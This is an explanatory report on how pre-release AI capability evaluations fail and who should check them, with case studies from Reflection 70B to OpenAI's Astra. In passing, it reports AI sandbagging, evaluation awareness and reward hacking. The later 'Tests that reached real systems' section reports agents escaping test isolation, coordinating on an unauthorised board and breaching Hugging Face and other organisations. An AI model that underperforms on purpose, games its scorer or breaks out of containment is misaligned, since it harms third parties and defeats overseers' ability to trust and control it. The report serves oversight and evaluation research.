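# Checking AI capability results before release: how evaluation fails and who is responsible for its validity

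## What testing before release decides, and when a bad result becomes a governance failure

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI model before its developer releases it or uses it internally. Developers publish some of the results in a system card, a report released with the model that describes its tests and safeguards. They use the results to show customers how well the model writes code or answers scientific questions. They also use the results to judge whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network, and then to decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what safeguards.

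All of this depends on validity, the degree to which a result supports the claim or decision based on it. Outsiders can rarely judge validity themselves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) begin their case for outside inspection of the leading AI companies by observing that users, investors, insurers and policymakers see very little of how those companies build, test and safeguard their systems.

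### How a test produces a score

The simplest evaluation gives a model an input and applies a rule to the output. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* names the parts. A task is a single problem with a criterion for success, and each attempt at it is a trial. A grader scores the attempt and can be code, another AI model or a person. The transcript is the full record of what the model wrote and did. The outcome is the state of things afterwards, which can differ from what the transcript says. For example, an agent (a model that works through many steps with software tools) may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

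A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Its main weakness is contamination, which occurs when a model is exposed to the test questions, the answers or close copies of them. The score then no longer measures ability on unseen tasks. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) compares training on test data to seeing the exam paper before the exam. Some benchmark makers therefore keep a held-out set, which they hide from developers so that nobody can train a model on it.

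Testers always run a model inside a harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and limits they put around it. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) count prompt format, settings and execution context as part of what a test measures, and note that details as small as the spacing of the text can change performance considerably. A score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harness that produced it.

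Testers also differ in how hard they try to draw out a model's best performance, which is called elicitation. Elicitation matters most when the worry is misuse, because a determined attacker will try hard too. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, testers use the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. OpenAI still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in the world.

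Someone then has to combine the results of the trials. Suppose a model solves a task 75% of the time and gets three attempts. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, about 42%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%. Anthropic calls these measures pass^k and pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. A shop that wants an agent to process refunds should look at the 42%, while anyone worried about a hacker who can try again after each failure should look at the 98%.

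Graders also make mistakes. In one test, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the simulated customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the grader marked it as a failure. The opposite error happens in reward hacking, when a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

### From score to decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, OpenAI sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer's own rules require added safeguards or a halt. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat. It needs safeguards even during development,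 and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate ones.

Before release, OpenAI runs each covered model through automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score the company chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability being tested. Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts. If the model is over a threshold, the group also weighs a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and how well they work. The group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

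If no automated test reaches its indicative threshold, the group may end this process early by concluding that the model lacks High or Critical capability and recommending no further action. A falsely low score probably does the most damage here, because nobody investigates further.

The rulebook dates from April 2025. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way. The advisory group and the board committee still appear in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November. According to that document, a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public.

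On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that a few days of internal tests, together with expert assessments, had left the company unable to rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra. OpenAI was acting cautiously on an uncertain result. After more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first model at the Critical level on 1 September. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A Critical rating can be combined with tight limits on access. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

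Those tests measured hacking ability, but everyday coding benchmarks also affect safety decisions. OpenAI wrote in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) that its benchmark results inform deployment and safety decisions, including those under the Preparedness Framework, and that flawed evaluations can end up "misrepresenting safety cases". A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those engineers write in aviation and nuclear power. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called for similar structured safety documents before any developer continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts. If a safety case holds that a model cannot write working attack code, and the evidence is a test that rejected working code, the argument fails.

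Buyers also read the scores. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) describe benchmarks as central to how companies release and market AI tools, and cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score well on the ARC-AGI benchmark. The US standards agency NIST lists procurers among those who need its statistical guidance on such results. Investors and insurers have the same need but less information. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers now exclude AI-related harm altogether, in part because they cannot characterise the risk.

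Regulators come last in the chain. As Eriksson and colleagues point out, the EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices line up with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice, and named the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to released covered models and, for some risks, to models in internal use. Much of what a regulator reads in OpenAI's account of its risks therefore comes from OpenAI's own tests. The law offers little help in judging those tests. El Filali and Bedar find that regulators demand evaluation without defining what would be sufficient, and NIST acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

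### Which way errors mislead

How much harm a wrong score does depends on its direction and on the purpose of the test.

| What goes wrong | How the score errs | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination of a capability test | Too high | Buyers pay for ability that the model lacks on new tasks; the developer may conclude, wrongly, that the model has crossed a threshold |
| Reward hacking, or a grader that accepts wrong work | Too high | The model gets credit for work it did not do |
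| Contamination of a safety test | Too safe | False reassurance: the model gives good answers to familiar prompts and may fail on others |
| A faulty test that rejects correct work | Too low | A dangerous ability stays under the threshold |
| Weak elicitation | Too low | The ability appears only when users or attackers try harder |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | A sound test misses a dangerous ability |

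A false alarm wastes money and time. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute, and a mistaken Critical rating could halt a project. A missed ability is worse, because the model is released without the safeguards its real level calls for. Anthropic's guide warns that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many trials, the most likely explanation is a broken task. But zeros on a test of weapons knowledge look like good news, so evaluators may be tempted not to investigate them.

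Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. Eriksson and colleagues cite work showing that developers can program a model to do it, and the Preparedness Framework also accounts for the possibility that a model tends to do it unprompted. OpenAI plans to respond by using elicitation to overcome the problem or by assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may also change how it behaves. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a news summary of a recent OpenAI article, reports that the company accepts that a model can pass its safety tests and still act differently in real use.

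A developer with a product to sell wants a high capability score, but may prefer a low score on a threshold test because crossing the threshold brings cost and delay. The same coding benchmark can be used for both marketing and threshold testing. A checker who looks only for inflated scores will miss scores that are too low, which are the errors that matter most for safety.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

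Brundage and colleagues distinguish three activities that press releases often conflate. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification determines whether a specific claim is true. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

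Say a developer announces that its model solved 62% of the tasks in a benchmark. A third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that runs its own tests on the model, might get 55% on a different benchmark and never look at the 62% at all. Somebody verifying the claim would go to the transcripts and settings behind it and find out whether the model really scored 62% under the stated conditions. An auditor, an outside organisation that verifies a developer's claims and practices against a standard using non-public information, would also want to know whether the company followed its own rules in producing the number and acting on it. (Audits differ in how much they take on trust, and Brundage and colleagues grade them by level of assurance.)

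The Ada Lovelace Institute found in 2024 that people in the field understood both "evaluation" and "audit" in different ways, so saying that outsiders "evaluated" a model may not mean that anyone checked the developer's own figures.

### Four conditions for a proper check

A governance failure is a decision based on a result that nobody with the duty, access, independence and power to act has checked. To see why all four matter, suppose a company tests a new model on 50 hacking tasks, and its rules require extra safeguards if the model solves 20. The model solves 11, but the test harness cut off every attempt after ten minutes. With an hour per attempt, the model would have solved 26.

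Suppose first that nobody is responsible for checking the run. An engineer on another team could open the transcripts and see many attempts stop mid-command. But she assumes the testers have looked, the testers assume the reviewers will, and the 11 goes into the system card. Developers have few obligations in practice too. The Ada Lovelace Institute described evaluation in 2024 as voluntary and at the company's discretion, and under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI brings in outside testers when it decides a deployment warrants it.

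An outside firm with black-box access would see the model's outputs but not its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), its training data or the company's internal records, where the time limit is recorded. The firm could run its own tests, and might even get a higher score, but it could not find out why the company got 11. Most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues in January 2026. Some companies have begun to give outsiders more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data among the things that OpenAI will let four outside assessors see as their work requires.

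One example of a checker with full access and no independence is the manager who promised the launch date. He sees the truncated attempts and counts them as ordinary failures. He need not be lying; the 11 is the result he hoped for, so he stops looking. Brundage and colleagues call the developer's position a structural conflict of interest and describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. An outside contractor who needs the company's next contract has a similar conflict.

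Finally, a reviewer needs enough power that someone must respond to its findings. Otherwise, a model can ship even after an independent reviewer with access to every record has reported a fault. Experts interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute said that evaluation results did not always change release decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a clear duty and can call for more evidence, but its members are company leaders, and it only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership may reject. Judged on these four conditions, the group is a serious internal check that falls short on independence and power.

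A wrong score is not in itself a governance failure. Measurement goes wrong in every field, and the test in the invented case could have come from careful people who misjudged how long the tasks would take. OpenAI had itself recommended the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro before its own audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it then publicly withdrew the recommendation. That was an honest error, and it came to light because OpenAI checked. A company that releases a model based on a score nobody properly checked has had a governance failure even if the score happens to be correct. This standard is reasonable for a score used to decide whether a model capable of serious cyberattacks is released without safeguards, though it may seem severe for a chart in a sales brochure, where the stakes hardly justify a full check.

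## How testing before release has failed: unverified, selective, late and unsafe evaluations

Most public disputes over AI test results since 2024 began when someone outside a company compared two numbers that should have matched. That person could take the comparison only as far as their access allowed. In several cases, the people best placed to check had a financial stake or a launch date to meet.

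### Reflection 70B: scores that outsiders could not reproduce

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, chief executive of the AI writing startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a model he had made by further training Meta's freely available Llama 3.1. He called it the world's top open-source model and, according to IBM, claimed that it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on every benchmark tested. The scores came from Sahil Chaudhary, whose startup Glaive had also supplied the training data. According to VentureBeat (2024), Shumer later revealed that he had invested what he said was a small amount in Glaive.

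Some developers acted on the claim at once. Yuchen Jin of the cloud company Hyperbolic Labs, for example, worked late to host the model for the public. But people who reran the benchmarks could not get the announced scores, and Shumer apologised within five days. VentureBeat reported that Chaudhary admitted nobody had yet reproduced the numbers he had given Shumer.

A month later Chaudhary published a post-mortem. He blamed a bug in the evaluation code, which mishandled responses from an outside service and inflated some results. The score fell from 79.7% to 70.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 99.2% to 95.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Two other scores dropped by about two points each, and two rose slightly.

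Before launch, the makers had used a standard tool to check for overlap between the training data and the test sets, The Decoder reported, and Chaudhary's later tests found no significant overlap either. But they had not asked another person to run the benchmarks, which would have been easier. Chaudhary conceded that they should not have launched without testing. He and Shumer had also not confirmed that outsiders could download and run the model.

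The corrected numbers are still the developer's own, and some people never accepted them. Users had noticed the online version of Reflection calling itself Claude, Anthropic's model, and suspected that the service was passing their questions on to Claude. Chaudhary denied it and released the weights, data and code so that others could check. One sceptic replied that a month was long enough to train a new model to fit the explanation. The published evidence does not settle that argument, but it shows that the launch scores were wrong. Outsiders found this out in days because the makers had put the model's weights online, so anyone with enough hardware could repeat the tests.

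### Llama 4: a real score for a different model

Arena (previously LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena) ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores gives the chance that one beats the other. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

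When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its launch text, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second. The downloadable version ranked 32nd once LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

Testers had already noticed that the released model performed worse than its rank suggested. LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, in which the experimental model's answers were longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customised to please human voters, and promised tighter rules. LMArena was well placed to prevent the problem, since it hosted the entry and could have asked for the released version before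 publishing a rank.

A fall of thirty places makes the difference in quality look larger than it was. The Decoder notes that the gaps between models on the leaderboard are often small, and when LMArena corrected for length and formatting, the experimental version dropped only to fifth. Another organisation, Artificial Analysis, at first scored the released models too low because its grader rejected some correct multiple-choice answers over their wording. Fixing this raised the smaller Llama 4 model's score on the organisation's index from 36 to 43.

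Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had put the word "experimental" in the entry's name and that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised entries. This fits the complaint in *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) that AI tests have no proctors or identity checks and that developers can report results selectively without breaking current norms. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied the separate charge that Meta had trained the model on test items, and attributed the uneven quality to hosting services that were still adjusting their software. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported. LeCun was by then harshly critical of much of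 Meta's AI operation, but his account on this point agrees with what LMArena had already shown.

### Picking the best of many private entries

Meta had other private entries besides the experimental Maverick. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected LMArena comparisons from January to March 2025 and identified 27 unreleased Meta variants on the main leaderboard just before the Llama 4 launch, along with ten from Google. Another 16 Meta variants on the leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. The public saw a model's score only if the company released that model.

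Choosing the best of many entries inflates a score even when the entries are equally good. Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of one model. Each copy's measured score is its true level plus a random error, because the number of votes is limited. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the 27 scores will on average be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues state the general rule that, if the scores vary at all, the expected maximum of two or more is greater than the expected value of any one.

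They also tried it with real votes. Two identical copies of a model from the AI company Cohere scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different late-stage versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

Arena disputed much of this. It objected that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between their scores was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a company that may keep the higher score and discard the lower one benefits from this kind of noise. Arena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. By its own analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, equivalent to winning 51.6% of votes instead of 50%, and the advantage disappears as new votes come in. The simulation by Singh and colleagues is weak evidence for a larger effect. They report a gain of about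 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another, and Arena notes that they chose the spread of the simulated scores themselves.

Fresh votes remove only the random part of the advantage, though. If one of 27 variants has a chatty style that voters enjoy, its lead on LMArena is real and will last, even if the style is no use to a company that wants its contracts summarised. Arena thinks it is good to help developers find their best model. Willison thought Arena did not address the paper's most interesting point, that a company could test dozens of models and leave the losing scores unpublished.

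Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they disclosed, and Arena was defending its main product. Arena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. Singh and colleagues found no private entries from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. The counts of private variants are the firmest part of the study, and Arena did not dispute them in its list of factual errors.

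Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company could test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena's plans were milder. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

### FrontierMath: a benchmark with an undisclosed sponsor

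Epoch AI, a research institute, announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. Its mathematics problems were new and unpublished, which was supposed to ensure that no model had already seen them. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved slightly more than 25% of them. Other leading models had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025).

On the day OpenAI announced o3, Epoch released a new version of its FrontierMath paper that acknowledged OpenAI's support. A forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, pointed out that earlier versions had lacked this acknowledgment. Mathematicians had written problems under confidentiality agreements, with instructions not to discuss them even by email, and many did not know that an AI company was funding the work.

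Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the questions and solutions to all but 50 held-out problems, which Epoch was still completing. For those, OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch told only some of them.

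Epoch staff said in comments under the forum post that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several commenters found this inadequate, both because the agreement was only verbal and because a company can keep problems out of training but still test every experimental version of a model on them, then continue with whichever version does best. The score then rises through selection, much as it does on LMArena. Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems or used them to select a model. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the 25% score was legitimate, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

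Epoch published that test in April 2025, after OpenAI had released o3, and the model scored about 10%. Differences in the model version, the computing used and the set of problems are probably enough to explain the 15-point drop, so it does not prove that OpenAI had exploited its access. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, points out that OpenAI had tested a pre-release version in December and that the set of problems had changed since. OpenAI's research chief said at the announcement that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model had used a great deal of computing on its answers. BusinessGhana describes the December figure as a likely upper bound, reached with more computing than the public version had. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, also found the released o3 significantly worse than the December preview, according to The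 Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

OpenAI's score may have been accurate for the model it tested, but customers could not buy that model. The undisclosed funding misled readers in December, who thought that a disinterested institute had kept the answers from everyone. Epoch AI could not check the claim at the time because it had not finished a held-out set. Other experts could not check it either, because Epoch may not share the commissioned problems without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

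### Astra's changing scores

Disclosure was not much more orderly by the autumn of 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with a blog post full of comparisons, and the numbers kept changing after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page from the afternoon and evening of the launch with the version online a day later.

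| Result | First version | Later on 3 September | By 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, rate of hallucination (invented facts) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's previous model), rate of hallucination | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1, hardest FrontierMath problems | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hardest FrontierMath problems | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

OpenAI said that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the supporting software and the run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Some changes favoured competitors, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a health benchmark. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are not unusual because the model and the test settings are often still changing in the last days before a launch.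 He wanted companies to state what had changed whenever they revised a score.

A fall from 4.2% to 2% could be noise or a real change, depending on how many questions the test contained. With 100 independent questions, the standard error of a 4.2% rate is about 2 percentage points, so chance could easily produce this difference. With 5,000 questions, it is about 0.3 points, and chance is a very poor explanation. Astra's system card does not give the number of questions. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the card contained "barely any details about the evaluation". A buyer could see that the figure had halved and then doubled again within about a day, but could not tell which version to believe.

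### Late reports and short tests

A system card can inform a decision about using a model only if it is available when people start using the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. Before the card came out, TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) reported Google's explanation that the release was experimental, that it had already done safety testing, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Until the card appeared, outsiders had to take Google's word that it had done the safety testing.

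OpenAI gave a different reason in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get one. In July xAI released Grok 4, which it did present as a leading model, and published its card only in August. The companies were choosing which models needed a report and when it was due. (Legal duties to report are a separate matter, and they have changed since.)

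Testing time had also shrunk. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers were getting days for work that had previously taken months. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its process more efficient. This is plausible for tests that a computer can run and score by itself, but less convincing for work in which specialists have to think of new ways to attack a model and review what it did.

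A year later, in July 2026, some outside evaluators described the same pressure in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, saying they were getting days instead of weeks for testing. They also often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, with a cap on each tester's use, so even a longer period might not have been enough for a thorough test.

The best-documented example is Astra. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days of testing before the release. It cut down its assessment to fit and then got only four days, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, puts the time often needed for an independent evaluation at 20 business days or more. OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical for hacking,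 so this was clearly not a minor release.

The public knows about the shortfall because SecureBio could disclose it, but SecureBio could not make OpenAI wait. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation nonprofit METR, said the periods are short and access is limited because companies let testers in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios.

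A short test can be enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability. SecureBio's four days would have been plenty if it had found one on the first morning. But when testers find nothing, a reader cannot tell whether the ability is absent or the testers ran out of time.

### Tests that reached real systems

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's openly available AI models. According to Axios, OpenAI's models carried out the breach autonomously during safety testing. Forlini reports that the benchmark involved was ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test created earlier that year.

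The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from other people's computers, but the barriers failed. METR investigated afterwards and reported in August, in its *Brief independent investigation*, that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI ran the test and was responsible for the barriers. Hugging Face bore the consequences without having agreed to any of it.

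Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been behind it. Since OpenAI learned of the containment failure a week after the attack, it cannot have been watching the test closely enough to stop it.

The breach also weakened the test as a measurement. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, which is close to reward hacking and makes their scores hard to trust. The run unintentionally revealed much about what the agents could do to a real company. *Path to Astra* recounts that OpenAI then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning it was using to prepare its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

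Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Code from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Again, the company that owned the tests was responsible for configuring them. At the end of August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. NPR links both companies' plans for more outside evaluation to these incidents.

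The harm to Hugging Face came from a test before release, so more outside evaluation before release would not have protected it. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues in comments quoted by Axios that public deployment is no longer the important barrier, because a capable and badly behaved model can do damage during training or internal testing. On that view, someone should have to confirm that the test environment is sealed before a hacking test starts, and should be able to call the test off. Chan agrees that tighter isolation and monitoring help, but doubts that anyone can build a secure container for a system much smarter than its builders. If he is right, deciding whether to run a test at all on the most capable models is also a safety decision.

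### The condition missing in each case

Several cases failed more than one of the four conditions for a proper check, and the table lists the failure that probably mattered most.

| Case | What exposed the problem | Main condition missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection 70B, 2024 | Outsiders reran the benchmarks | Duty: nobody had to repeat the tests before launch |
| Llama 4 on LMArena, 2025 | Users compared the released model with its rank | Duty: nobody had to confirm that the entry matched the release |
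| Private variants on LMArena, 2025 | Singh and colleagues collected and traced the entries | Access: outsiders could not see the discarded scores |
| FrontierMath and o3, 2024–25 | A forum post noticed the acknowledgement; Epoch ran its own test | Independence: OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and owned the problems |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, 2025 | Journalists and researchers looked for the reports | Access: users had no account of the tests at release |
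| Astra's changing scores, 2026 | Forlini compared archived pages | Access: the system card left out basic details of a test |
| SecureBio's test of Astra, 2026 | SecureBio disclosed its conditions | Power: the evaluator could not insist on more time |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, 2026 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Power: nobody stopped the run when the isolation failed |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests, 2026 | Anthropic disclosed the breaches | Duty: nobody appears to have confirmed the isolation before the tests began |

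## Establishing what was measured and whether the test is sound

Before looking for leaked answers or cheating, a checker needs to know exactly what the developer ran and whether the tasks were fair. Only the people who ran the test can say what they ran, but anyone with the tasks and enough skilled reviewers can judge whether the tasks are fair.

### The record behind a score

A published score usually consists of a model's name, a benchmark's name and a percentage. A checker should ask for the rest of the record, because each missing item can hide a different error.

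| What the record should state | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | The developer tested one model and released another, as with Llama 4 on LMArena |
| Test version and split (the subset of tasks used) | Two scores with the same name come from different tasks |
| Harness and prompts | The surrounding software lifted the model's score or held it back |
| Tools and active safeguards | The model could look things up, or it refused questions that it was able to answer |
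| Attempts per task | The developer reports the best of many tries as if it were one try |
| Compute | The score needed more computing than customers will get, as probably happened with o3 on FrontierMath |
| Exclusions | Failed tasks have dropped out of the total |
| Scoring rule and grader | The grader rejects correct work or accepts wrong work |
| Uncertainty | Chance could explain the lead over a rival |
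| Contamination checks | The model may have seen the answers |
| Who ran and paid for the test | The tester had a stake in the result |

The harness alone can change a score tenfold. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that on a shortened version of the coding benchmark SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one called CodeR. Someone who saw only the lower score would have badly underestimated the model.

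Exclusions are easier to miss. Suppose a model solves 400 of 500 tasks, a score of 80%. If the developer leaves out 20 failures because the harness crashed on them, the score becomes 400 out of 480, or 83%. That may be reasonable, but if another company counts its crashes as failures, the two scores are not comparable.

In an example from *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A rival that scores 87 may therefore be no better. With 500 tasks and a score near 81%, the margin is still about 3.4 points either way. NIST tried a more refined statistical method on 22 leading models and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely. But no confidence interval accounts for broken tasks. If a sixth of the tasks reject correct answers,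 adding more tasks of the same quality narrows the interval without correcting the score.

### Four proposals for a standard record

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a checklist for company reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Many of its items cover basics such as the number of questions, the exact model version and the number of runs. Others cover the decision based on the results. A developer following STREAM states which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong, and whether it fixed those conditions before testing. It also states how long people had to interpret the results before release and whether there was any notable disagreement.

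The checklist would have helped with OpenAI's report on o3, for which the company turned a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols into an open-ended one. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such a change can improve a test, but outsiders can interpret the new score only if the developer documents the change. They suggest that the developer share any details that could help someone build a weapon with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could complete every line for a poor test. The summary checklist also has no line on contamination.

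NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks of language models and agents in any subject. Its three parts deal with choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language blog's account of the draft, highlights several practical measures. Evaluators plant canary strings, unique sequences that later help show whether a model was trained on the test. They set a budget for each agent, for example 500,000 weighted tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and record settings such as how much reasoning effort the model may use.

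AI 800-2 is voluntary. NIST released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. As of December, that draft appears to be the only version. In their comment, *NIST benchmark reliability*, Princeton researchers urged NIST to treat a model's reliability as an objective alongside its accuracy. The NIST centre behind the draft has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. In November, the centre released another draft for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring uplift, the help a model gives people beyond what they already know.

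Governments have also produced joint guidance. NAAIMES, a network of ten members including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, completed its first best-practice document in July, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The document (NAAIMES, 2026) doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or how to interpret its results, so an evaluator could follow it and still run a test full of faulty tasks.

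In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a website that assembles evaluation records from what people have already published. It shows which benchmark each score comes from, which part of the benchmark was used, what was measured and who reported it. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced-mathematics part of a benchmark called MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. The site also marks missing information, but it gives no grades and sets no pass mark.

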